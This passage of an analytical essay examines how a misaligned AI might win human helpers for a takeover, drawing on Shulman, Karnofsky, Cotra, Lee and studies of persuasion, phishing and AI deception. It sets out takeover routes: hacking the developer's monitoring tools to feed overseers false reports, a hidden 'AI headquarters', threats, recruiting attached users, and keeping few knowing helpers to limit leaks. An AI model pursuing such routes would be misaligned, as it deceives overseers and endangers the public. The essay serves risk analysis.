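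Shulman thought a misaligned AI would have plenty of arguments for siding with it. It could say that it had never agreed to obey the governments it was created under, that it had nothing against people staying alive, and that whoever made a deal with it would do better than everyone else. It could also threaten the country or its leader. And it might negotiate better than any human politician, helped by secrets it had stolen.

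Even sensible leaders might accept the AI's offer. If each government believes that another will soon accept, each may do best by accepting now, even though all of them would be safer if everyone refused. The deal could still fail. A country that expects to catch up by itself within a few months has little reason to take the risk. Leaders might doubt the AI's claim to have other bidders, since it would say so whether or not it was true. They could also take the first instalment of technology and then tell the Americans where the AI was.

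The AI might need only one government to accept. Shulman recalls that in the opening battles of the Iraq wars, American forces inflicted perhaps 100 casualties for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were better aimed. An AI that improved a small country's weapons by that much could soon make the country too dangerous to attack.

### Cortés and his allies

Shulman used the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire to show that such alliances can work. Peoples who resented the Aztecs rallied around a small Spanish force with better weapons. They did most of the fighting, and afterwards they too gradually came under Spanish rule. Shulman credits the comparison to an OpenAI employee, probably referring to AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. That piece includes the caveats that its author is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about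 AI.

Shulman's numbers are right. According to Michel Oudijk and Matthew Restall's chapter in *Indian Conquistadors* (Matthew and Oudijk, 2007), about 500 Spaniards and at least 24,000 indigenous allies fought at the siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, or 48 allies for every Spaniard. Oudijk and Restall describe the Spaniards' "utter dependence" on them.

But the allies were not naive. The most important came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before joining them, so they had seen what Spanish soldiers could do. In UNC Press Blog's *Laura E. Matthew on Indigenous conquistadors and complex identities in Guatemala* (2012), the historian Laura Matthew criticises accounts that treat the allies as dupes. She says they helped plan the campaigns and pursued their own goals, based on what they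 already knew of war and empire. According to Dyck's *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), Restall now thinks even the phrase "native allies" is misleading, because local leaders often forged the alliances themselves.

Spain's native allies knew whom they were joining, but their experience of empire led them to expect the wrong kind of overlord. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that a victorious state in the region normally taxed the losers and left their politics, religion and economy alone. Spain, however, was starting to build an empire that controlled all three directly.

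A human ally of an AI could make the same mistake by expecting it to rule like a dictator, which would be bad for most people but tolerable for the dictator's friends. Dictators have to look after their friends because they need soldiers, officials and tax collectors. An AI with enough robots could fill those roles without people, so it would not have to look after its human allies.

The word "gradually" in Shulman's account covers a long time. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century. Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes papers on Tlaxcala's royal privileges dating from 1732 to 1808, and Tlaxcalans kept reminding the crown of their services to Cortés for centuries after the conquest. Allies who settled in Guatemala ranked above the local Maya and governed themselves. Dyck notes that, according to a recent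 history by Stefan Rinke, life improved for some of the Aztecs' former subjects, at least for a while. Others did much worse. On one expedition to San Salvador, 300 indigenous soldiers set out and 140 came back. It isn't obvious that Tlaxcala, at least, would have done better by staying out of the alliance.

The comparison fails here because Spain still needed the Tlaxcalans, who fought in its wars from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. Spain also had a king and courts that could hear complaints. A self-sufficient AI would not need human soldiers, and its allies would have no higher authority to petition. The comparison may also overstate the power of alliances, since Restall attributes the Spanish conquests partly to epidemics.

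Shulman doubts that people facing an AI would all be on the same side. Carballo rejects the old charge that the Tlaxcalans were traitors to their people, and they had been fighting the Aztecs for decades before any Spaniard arrived. Likewise, a government that has spent decades preparing for war with its neighbour may not feel much solidarity with that neighbour when an AI makes an offer.

### Why an AI's promise is hard to trust

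Economists and political scientists have a standard way to think about promises between parties who could fight instead. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies it to a conflict between AI systems and people. Imagine two sides dividing a pot of resources. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, but the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of it. If the AI's chance of winning is *p*, then on average

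the AI gets *p*(1 − *d*) by fighting, and people get (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

The amounts the two sides can expect from war add up to 1 − *d*, where *d* is the fraction of the pot that war would destroy. That is less than the whole pot, so there is always a way to divide the pot that leaves both sides better off than fighting. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each can expect 40% from fighting, so any deal that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

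The problem begins when one side is getting stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI's chance of winning later rises to 90%.

| | AI's chance of winning | AI's average share from fighting | People's average share from fighting | AI's share in deals that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| Later | 90% | 72% | 8% | 72% to 92% |

An AI's promise to share everything equally would be a reasonable deal at first, but later the AI would get 50% by keeping its word and 72% by fighting. People can foresee this, so they have no reason to believe the promise, even if the AI is sincere when it makes it. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem and expects it to be severe with AI, because AI systems may improve quickly and in sudden jumps. He warns that it could lead either side to attack early.

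Goldstein is writing about war between AI and humanity as a whole, so applying the model to a single helper stretches it. The technician in the warehouse can't fight a war, but she can stop work or call the police. That gives her bargaining power while the AI depends on her servers, but she loses it once the AI has copies running elsewhere.

The helper's own work takes away her leverage over the AI. Goldstein notes that some deals are unstable because the deal itself shifts power. Israel and its neighbours faced this problem over the Golan Heights, since whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage and could then demand more. Server farms and robot factories shift power in the same way, because a country that builds them for an AI gives it the means to do without that country.

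Rewarding helpers immediately solves part of the problem. If the AI hands over a weapon design each time a country completes a server hall, neither side can cheat the other out of more than one instalment. This works until the country completes the hall that makes the AI self-sufficient. The AI then has no reason to hand over anything more, and it may be able to take back what it has already given. Some rewards are also hard to check. A government can test whether a new drug works much more easily than it can find a back door hidden in its air-defence software.

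Immediate payment would appeal most to people who are not thinking far ahead, such as a man whose creditors are demanding their money or a president who expects a coup this month. They might accept an offer that a more secure person would see through.

The AI would have to trust its helpers too, since any of them could take the money and report it. Companies that want to turn one AI against another face the same difficulty. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, suggested rewarding misaligned AIs that come forward and help expose others. The AIs would have to believe the offer, though, and he pointed out that they will have read all the papers in which researchers deceived them.

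### Could an AI simply talk people into it?

An AI might not need to pay people or promise them anything if it could persuade them that helping was right. Karnofsky thinks this risk is overrated, at least when it means persuading strangers. He argues that a million more scientists would make a field progress much faster, but a million more experts would add little to an attempt to persuade people of something. Political campaigns spend enormous sums trying to change votes, and researchers rarely find a large effect. The methods that do work are quite simple, such as drawing attention to issues on which the voter already agrees with the candidate.

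Some experiments find that AI systems are as good as the best human persuaders at changing people's minds. Karnofsky answers that these studies tend to cover subjects that people have hardly thought about and won't act on. Changing what somebody does is much harder. He added that this could be wrong, and that tests of political persuasion should give some warning if it is. Shulman, who takes the risk of an AI takeover very seriously, also told Patel that people resist persuasion a good deal and that AI propaganda would be no "magic weapon".

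This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could persuade whole populations, but a weaker one against the idea that it could recruit a few dozen helpers. An election campaign needs to move the average voter, while an AI looking for helpers does not. If an AI approached a million people and persuaded one in 10,000, it would have 100 helpers, even though the average effect would be too small for most studies to detect. However, it would also have made a suspicious offer to 999,900 other people, some of whom would tell someone.

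### Attachment to a particular AI

An AI that already knew its targets well could avoid most of those refusals. Karnofsky's doubts about persuasion do not apply to friends and lovers, because he thinks people care more about their relationships than about their beliefs. He described an AI companion that tells its user it loves her, that the world is unfair to them both, and that they deserve unmonitored data centres. He asked what would happen if, hypothetically, 1% or 10% of the population had a companion like that and were completely loyal to it.

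Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky on 80,000 Hours, was less worried. He said he would rather play a computer game than chat with an AI companion, and supposed that users might at most do fairly innocuous things for one. Karnofsky replied that people have done wild and violent things when their friends believed in them.

An AI would also not need to make credible promises to people who are attached to it. A woman who helps an AI because she loves it is not waiting for a reward, and she might not care much about the plan's purpose as long as it keeps the AI running.

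Some people become attached to particular AI models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, despite renewed protests. Users' attachment had helped keep the model available for several months after OpenAI first decided to retire it.

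The campaign for GPT-4o was far from helping a misaligned AI. The campaigners acted openly and legally, and there is no evidence that GPT-4o organised them. Their protest resembles the one by Coca-Cola customers when the company changed its recipe in 1985. Some other users have posted messages online on behalf of a chatbot persona, a character the chatbot took on over long conversations. These users come closer to being knowing helpers, because they knew an AI had written the messages and they wanted to spread them. But posting a message takes almost no effort, and it is often unclear whether the chatbot was pursuing a goal or just role-playing with its user.

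Surveys of AI companionship mostly measure how often people use chatbots and how they feel about them, so they don't show who would knowingly help a misaligned AI. A man who calls a chatbot his closest friend might still refuse to give it his employer's passwords, and a colleague who feels nothing for it might sell it the same passwords for $500. Karnofsky would like someone to track how many people say they are in love with an AI. That would be useful, but it would still measure affection. There seems to be no published survey or experiment that measures how many people would knowingly help an AI against its developer's wishes, or how much they would risk to do so.

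### Believing that AI should inherit the world

Some people think AI should have more power, whether or not they are fond of any particular system. Computer scientist and Turing Award winner Richard Sutton has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not resist it. Others hold the more modest view that AI systems may be able to suffer and deserve some protection.

A misaligned AI could appeal to either group. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if he were an AI trying to take over, one of his top strategies would be to point out how badly people were treating him. This would win him "legitimate human allies" and give him an excuse for his other actions. This is one reason he wants companies to find out what AI systems prefer and accommodate those preferences where they can, for example by letting a model end a conversation. He thinks this is the right thing to do anyway,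 but it would also give a misaligned AI less to complain about.

Neither opinion commits anyone to helping a misaligned AI. A person can believe that AI systems should have rights and want parliaments to grant them. Someone who expects AI to inherit the world may have firm views about which AI deserves to, and might reject one that lies to its developers and wants only more computers. Most people with radical opinions about human politics never join a plot, and there is no obvious reason why people with radical opinions about AI would be different.

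A believer who did join could be more useful than any hired helper. She would need no payment, and if she shared the AI's real aims, it could tell her the truth about its plan.

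## Which kind of helper a takeover would need

Such a believer would also be rare, so an AI would probably rely on unwitting helpers wherever they were enough. The table lists six things an AI might need for a takeover and what each kind of helper could do to provide them.

| What the AI needs | Is unwitting help enough? | What a knowing helper adds |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes. Customers can pay for honest work, and mules can move stolen funds without realizing it. | She keeps the account open after the bank starts asking questions. |
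| Legal identity | Yes, at first. An accountant can register a company for a client she has never met. | He stays on as director for years, meets officials in person and lies about who is behind the company. |
| Servers | Yes, for a small site, or if the AI stays on its developer's own machines. | She hides the machines, or leaves them running after an order to switch them off. |
| Construction | Yes, if the builders and buyers think they know what the result is for. | He gets a strange project past inspectors and suspicious staff. |
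| Official decisions | Often. An honest minister can act on bad advice or a forged message. | She confirms the order when somebody checks, and overrules colleagues who object. |
| Protection once discovered | Rarely. Most people stop helping when they learn the purpose. | He warns the AI and refuses to hand over the site or, if he runs a country, defends it with an army. |

For the first five needs, a knowing helper mainly makes the arrangement last longer. Knowing helpers matter more for protection, because people who helped only out of ignorance are little use to an AI once its plan is public. How much protection the AI needs depends on how it tries to take over.

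### A takeover that nobody notices

Shulman told Patel that an AI might not have to escape from its developer. The tools that companies use to train, test and monitor their AI systems are software. An AI that hacked the computers running those tools could control what its developers saw, so they would keep receiving good reports after they had lost control of the AI.

After that, companies would build more data centres and chip factories because AI was making them money. Governments that feared falling behind their rivals would order robot factories and automated weapons, and AI systems would design these with hidden weaknesses. Patel compared this to a demonstration by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, that he could give himself secret access to other people's Unix machines. The takeover would become visible when a government gave its largely automated army an order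 and the army did not obey.

Almost everyone in this scenario is an unwitting helper, although they all know they are working with AI. The AI would not need to split the work among them to hide its purpose. A general could read the complete plans for the robot army and visit every factory without learning what the army was for, because the only sign of its purpose would be in the software. He would also defend the project against critics, since he would believe it was his own. Unwitting helpers would give the AI all the protection it needed until the last moment.

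The only conspirators would be AI systems, and Shulman assumes that they would all join in when they saw a chance. If one reported the others, the plan could fail. He calls their position "astonishingly difficult". While people still control the servers, training rewards an AI for whatever people rate highly, which would include a good plan for putting down a robot rebellion. Developers can stage fake opportunities to rebel and see which systems take them. An AI that expects a newer model to replace it may not be able to wait several years for the robot factories. Shulman nevertheless put the chance of a forcible AI takeover, by any route, at one in four or one in five when he spoke to Patel in 2023.

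### An AI headquarters

An AI that could not deceive its developer for that long would need somewhere else to run. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky calls such a place an "AI headquarters", meaning property that AI systems control, where they can run servers, do research and build robots or weapons without anybody switching them off. He argues that even a huge population of AIs would be vulnerable without one, because most of their servers would be in a few places that people could attack or shut down.

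Karnofsky suggests that people could hold this property for the AI, which could pay them in inventions or advice on making money. They would use some of the proceeds to rent more servers. To outsiders, the group might look like a few people running an investment firm that needed a lot of computers. Karnofsky thinks this could happen even if people had cautiously limited themselves to a small number of AIs. One of these AIs would hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people, and buy more computing power as the money came in.

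These people might not have to know they were helping a misaligned AI. An unwitting letting agent, electrician and freelancer could set up the warehouse, and an unwitting accountant could register the company that leased it. Keeping the warehouse running for years would be harder, because the company would have to file accounts and renew its lease, and somebody would have to talk to the fire inspector. An unwitting director could do all this for a firm that seemed ordinary, but she would have more chances each year to wonder why it had no customers and why nobody had ever met the owner. With one knowing director to handle these problems, the company could use a hundred unwitting contractors.

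The journalist Timothy B. Lee raised several objections to Karnofsky's scenario in the comments on an article in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He argued that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers could not simply start building factories for killer robots. Nearly everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers would figure out what they were making, and some would report it. If the AI chose a remote island instead, it would first have to build a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops around the world could make small arms, but a global war would also require heavy equipment.

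One reader replied that an AI would not need co-conspirators, because it could hijack systems that already direct millions of people. If it controlled the software at an Amazon warehouse, it could send any product to any address while the staff went on packing boxes as usual. Lee had trouble seeing how traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones would lead to taking over the world. The reader is right that an AI could easily get unwitting help from a very large number of people, but Lee is right that this help would fall far short of what an army could provide.

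Lee's objections are strongest against a weapons factory and weaker against a data centre, where officials are used to signing non-disclosure agreements and workers expect to see servers. The headquarters Karnofsky describes might not need to make heavy weapons, since one of his suggestions is that the AIs there could break into computer systems worldwide and disable everyone else's equipment.

He also thinks a headquarters could survive being partly found out. People might see that the AIs there wanted autonomy and had done some unethical things, but not realize how large the threat was. By the time they understood this, the site might have weapons that made governments reluctant to attack it, as they are reluctant to attack many small countries.

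### Bargaining in the open

An AI could also say what it is and what it wants, for example while offering technology to a government that has fallen behind its rivals. This requires knowing helpers from the start, since the offer makes little sense to leaders who don't know who is making it.

It might require only a few knowing helpers, though. A president, her security chief and a few ministers could accept the deal and tell everyone else that they were working on a national AI programme. The engineers who built the server halls would then be unwitting helpers working for their own government, like the operators at Oak Ridge. But if a minister changed her mind, she could expose the whole arrangement, which none of the engineers could do.

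An AI could also make threats, such as threatening to release a deadly disease. Shulman argues that governments would then have to treat it somewhat like a nuclear power. They might know where its servers were but not dare to bomb them. Their only help would be leaving it alone, because they were forced to, but that could give it time to build robots. Shulman doesn't think such a threat would be enough for a takeover by itself.

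### When the plan comes out

Once the plan becomes public, unwitting helpers such as landlords, hauliers and banks stop cooperating. The AI can then rely only on machines, people who knowingly side with it, and people it can frighten into helping. Unless its machines can already do everything it needs, it must have enough knowing or coerced helpers to last until they can. Its need for such helpers therefore depends on the time between exposure and self-sufficiency.

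In a concealed takeover that succeeds, the AI may already be self-sufficient by the time anyone finds out. But an AI headquarters discovered early might have to hold out for years.

This argument seems broadly right, but exposure may not happen all at once. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key problem was working out who was behind the attack. While officials argued about that, most unwitting helpers would carry on. Some would continue even after an announcement, as some money mules do after their banks warn them. A helper who believes in a false cause may have heard in advance that the authorities would lie.

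People cannot easily withdraw some kinds of help. The crew of a power station might supply an AI's servers through the same grid that supplies the local hospital. Even with no loyalty to the AI, they would keep the station running for the hospital after the AI's plan came out, so somebody would have to find the servers and disconnect them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. An exposed AI could therefore keep its electricity for much longer than its rented space, which a landlord could take back within a day.

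A misaligned AI might stop needing willing helpers well before it became self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems might take over and stay in control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Those people would work because they had no choice. Shulman thinks that an AI with military control of a territory could prevent rebellion by watching everyone through their phones. If so, the AI would need willing helpers only until it could force everyone else to work. But somebody would have to do the forcing, and if the AI had too few armed robots, it would need human soldiers or police who knew whom they were serving.

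### How long AI will depend on people

Cotra's test for self-sufficient AI is whether AI systems could keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain the power stations and the buildings that house their chips. To keep growing, they would also have to mine quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more data centres. In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

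In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee disagreed by several decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra thinks the main problem is their intelligence. If she is right, better AI could make the existing designs useful, and the remaining limit would be how fast factories could produce them. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind those of humans. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Human bodies can also work for decades, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth buying. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go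 from a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots.

Lee's caution comes partly from experience. Six years before the interview, he wrote about small delivery robots at George Mason University that seemed to work well and looked ready to spread everywhere. The company behind them has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why.

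He also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies would probably have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge by then, because automating the work would be profitable. More capable systems could learn the rest on the job through trial and error.

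In the interview, Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. She would like somebody to track this number, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or "willing defectors" could make a takeover possible. She asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people, wearing cameras on their heads and taking directions from an AI through earpieces, could eventually keep an AI population going. Lee thought it would take far more, because the work is spread all over the world. A mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody there who can do the 1% of the job that robots can't. But he thought an AI could in theory run a society through people with earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hoped people would refuse.

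Based on these numbers, an AI exposed today probably could not replace its unwitting helpers with volunteers. If it won over one person in every 10,000, it would have about 800,000 volunteers from a world population of just over 8 billion, but it would need tens of millions. If it needed only a few thousand, 800,000 would be more than enough, although enough of them would still have to live near the right mines and power stations.

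At first, however, an exposed AI may need far fewer than tens of millions of people. It takes that many to keep supplying chips, power and everything else indefinitely. An AI that had to last only three years could use the chips it already had and do without the mines and chip factories. A small site might get by with a generator, a store of spare parts and a few technicians, as long as nobody found it. If Cotra is right, an AI exposed in 2030 might have to hold out for around six years. On Lee's median estimate, it would have to hold out for more than 40 years, longer than the chips and most of the technicians would last.

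### How long knowing helpers could keep the secret

Knowing helpers are most valuable after the plan comes out, but until then each of them might reveal it. A simple formula gives the risk:

*P* = 1 − exp(−*pNt*)

*P* is the probability that at least one person leaks, *N* is the number of people who know, *t* is the time in years, and *p* is each person's chance of leaking in a given year. The formula assumes that people leak independently and that *p* stays the same.

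*p* is hard to estimate. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) derives it from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed: the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unscientific forensic tests. Grimes assumed that the chance of a leak had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out. The NSA had about 30,000 staff and the programme stayed secret for about six years, so *p* is roughly 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by 180,000, or about 4 in a million.

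With that value, 1,000 people keeping an AI's secret would have a 2% chance of leaking it within five years. If *p* were 1%, 100 people would have a 95% chance of leaking it within three years. The table shows how much the result depends on *p*, using Grimes's lowest and highest estimates and, for comparison, 1%.

| Chance that one person leaks in a year | 10 people for three years | 100 people for three years | 1,000 people for three years |
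|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million (NSA) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2.45 in 10,000 (FBI) | 0.7% | 7% | 52% |
| 1 in 100 (assumed) | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |

Grimes's lowest estimate of *p* is probably much too low for an AI's helpers. To give conspirators the benefit of the doubt, he deliberately counted the entire NSA staff, though he says that far fewer are likely to have known about the programme. This spread the risk over thousands of people who could not have leaked the secret because they didn't know it. If only 300 people knew, *p* would be 100 times as high. An AI's unwitting helpers couldn't leak its secret either, so only the knowing ones belong in *N*.

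Other problems could make his estimates too high. All three secrets came out, and a sample that leaves out the secrets people kept will exaggerate how often people leak. Grimes admits this possibility but thinks his generous assumptions outweigh it. It can also be hard to say what counts as a leak. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's tests, first wrote several hundred letters to his superiors, who ignored them for years. A technician who told her sister about an escaped AI might have no more effect than those letters did.

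People also have very different reasons to keep quiet. The philosopher Charles Pigden, quoted in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, calls a conspiracy "defectible" if leaving it carries little penalty and brings a large reward. An NSA employee who talked risked prison. A technician who reported an escaped AI might receive a reward and the thanks of several governments, unless the AI found her first. She would also have a stronger motive than most whistle-blowers if she believed everyone she knew was in danger. A helper who believed in the AI's cause might never talk, while a coerced helper might talk as soon as she felt safe. A single value of *p* for all of them would not mean much.

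Critics also found mistakes in Grimes's mathematics. Three days after the paper appeared, a reader pointed out that Grimes had used a formula for a constant risk in cases where the number of conspirators changed (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). On some of his curves, the probability that a secret had already leaked fell as conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes fixed this in March (Grimes, 2016, *Correction*). The mistake did not affect his results for groups of constant size, which are the ones that matter here.

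Another critic in the same discussion, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody could derive a general value of *p* from three cases when one was more than 50 times the other two. Chris Bauch, the paper's editor, replied that three estimates were better than none. That is true, but it does little to support any particular number. Five years later, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) still used the lowest of the three estimates.

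His formula also has a flaw that the correction did not fix. In place of *pN* it uses 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which can never be more than one, so the expected number of leaks can't exceed one per year however many people know the secret. For 100 people with *p* at 1%, this lowers the three-year risk from 95% to 85%. In larger groups, the result depends heavily on the unit of time. Grimes calculated in 2016 that a conspiracy of about 714,000 drug company employees would take 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. In 2021 he got 45 weeks for about 887,000 employees, mostly because he had switched from years to weeks. The simpler formula gives about 43 weeks for the larger group with either unit.

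Even without a reliable estimate of *p*, the formula shows why an AI would want few knowing helpers. If *p* is 1% per person per year, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of ten people who know the secret will leak it within a year. Anyone who turned down an honest offer could also leak the plan.

An AI might get around this by telling people the truth as late as possible. It could rely on unwitting helpers for years, work out which of them would stay if they knew, and tell only those few when it was about to be found out, leaving them almost no time to leak. But its survival would then depend on how they reacted to very surprising news, and it could not test their reactions beforehand without revealing the plan.

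### Sceptics on both sides

Some people think that an AI's dependence on human labour makes a takeover implausible. Michael Vermeer of RAND writes in Scientific American that he and his colleagues studied how AI might wipe out humanity. They found that an AI would need to adopt that objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and survive without people afterwards. They concluded that each of their scenarios would be immensely difficult to carry out. Because an AI would depend on people, Lee thinks they should keep AI from controlling weapons and other vital infrastructure, and that this would do more good than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI.

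The sceptics have a good case that an AI would fail if somebody discovered it early. It would need far more people than it could plausibly recruit, and some of its recruits would talk. But Vermeer was studying extinction, which requires more of an AI than a takeover does. An AI that wanted only control could leave people alive and have them run the power stations. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that once people had lost control, the AI would have no need to hurry, so even a very slow plan might work.

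An AI's dependence on people also offers little protection against a concealed takeover, because people would supply the labour willingly. Shulman agrees that large server farms and complicated supply chains would make an AI vulnerable if it revealed itself early. He thinks they are most useful before that, because they give governments a chance to regulate the most advanced AI while governments still can.

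Others think a sufficiently capable AI would need very few helpers of either kind. Shulman mentions machines built from engineered living material, which could multiply as quickly as other organisms and would not need a worldwide network of factories. He also imagines equipment compact enough to rebuild an industrial economy from a few remote sites. An AI with such equipment could survive a war that destroyed everything else, so threats of retaliation might not deter it. Cotra thinks it is hard to rule out an AI directing laboratory research that leads to tiny self-copying machines. Lee doesn't rule it out either, but suspects such machines could take decades to develop.

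Nobody has built such machines, and Shulman says he prefers to emphasize methods that require less invention, since there is less doubt that they would work. If the machines are possible, an AI might need only a laboratory willing to do some unusual experiments, without any allies or headquarters. The staff could believe they were doing ordinary research for a client, and the AI's success might depend on none of them asking what the results were for.

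## Whether wariness stops people from helping unknowingly

Distrust of AI would stop the courier with the app from making his delivery only if he noticed that his customer was an AI or suspected what the parcel was for, and then turned the job down. If he also reported the job to someone who could act, he might stop the next courier as well.

People don't always take these four steps (noticing, suspecting, refusing and reporting) in that order, and they can skip some. The maintainer could refuse Mythos 5's code without noticing that an AI had written it. But someone who is wary mainly of AI, and not of odd jobs in general, depends heavily on noticing that an AI is involved.

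### Noticing that the client is an AI

Researchers usually study this with a Turing test, in which a person chats by text and tries to tell human from machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 people, 126 of them psychology students and the rest from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI on a split screen for five minutes, then said which was the person.

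In 1,023 games, interrogators tried to tell a real person from a machine. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a character to play, a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They picked it 36% of the time when its instructions told it to seem human but gave it no character. They were not just guessing, because they picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23% of its games. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, and an AI trying to pass as a person could presumably write its own character.

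Unlike a courier, the interrogators also knew that one of their two partners was a machine, had a real person to compare it with, and had nothing else to do. Even so, they mostly made small talk. In 19% of games they asked outright whether a partner was human, as the TaskRabbit worker did. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre to see what would happen, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few people tried either, and a courier who did so with a human customer might lose the job.

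Jones and Bergen asked the players their age, how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. None of these consistently predicted who would guess correctly.

People did better in a more recent experiment, reported in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), in which people and AI systems talked in small groups. The people generally told the two apart with relatively high accuracy, although they still mistook some of the AIs for humans. The AIs wrote most of the messages, which may have made them easier to identify. The AIs were poor judges and took too many of the other participants for people, so a courier could not have relied on a chatbot to check whether a contact was human.

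A job post gives a worker much less evidence of whether an AI wrote it than a conversation does. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) showed 803 people one piece of advice, 50 to 100 words long, and offered some of them £1 for guessing whether a person or an AI had written it. Of the 803, 401 guessed correctly, about what chance would give. The AI was GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, though the researchers had first removed its incoherent texts.

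Noticing that a client is an AI will also become less useful if ordinary customers routinely use AI agents to book couriers, since an AI client will then be no more suspicious than a client who books by phone.

### Suspecting what the work is for

Phishing emails use a false story to get someone to click a link or give up a password. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested personalised emails on 101 people in four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked, compared with 54% of those who got emails by human experts and 54% of those who got emails from a fully automated AI system. With only about 25 people per group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be luck.

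*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 7,700 people. The system started with an email address, searched for information about its owner and wrote a message tailored to that person. According to Phishing Tackle, a security company, these messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each. At that price, an AI could approach a million people for $30,000.

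Personal details seem to work by making a request look normal. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people with moderate knowledge of phishing rated 35 AI-written emails. The more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it (a correlation of −0.49).

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working Americans about their jobs and had GPT-4o write them phishing emails with four levels of personal detail. The first level used only the workplace, the second added the person's name and job title, the third their duties, and the fourth a colleague and a shared project. With each added level, the odds that a participant said they would click rose by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the first level to the fourth. However, details that were wrong, vague or out of place in an email made people more suspicious. The participants knew that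 every message was fake and only said what they would do, so their answers are a poor guide to how many would click at work.

The courier has even less reason for suspicion than someone reading a phishing email. The email has to contain a trap, such as a link, and its reader has been hearing about such traps for years. The courier gets his $40, and any harm comes later, to other people.

People are also slow to suspect an AI they already work with. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, 25 teams of three students played a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, each student answered a question alone and saw the AI's answer. The team then talked it over and divided points among the students and the AI according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever answered correctly.

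For ten rounds the AI answered correctly 75% of the time. For the next 15 it tried to lower the team's score, using a model of how people's trust changes to decide when to lie. It lied by agreeing with the most accurate player so far when that player was wrong, so the lie had a trusted teammate's support. A version of the AI that used a neural network trained on earlier games clearly lowered the scores of its 13 teams. The other 12 teams faced a simpler version, and their scores also fell, but the drop could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

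The students gave the AI fewer points as its mistakes added up, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the students learned to distrust it only after it had done significant harm. The students also learned the right answer at the end of every round, whereas a courier who leaves a parcel at a storage unit never finds out what happened to it.

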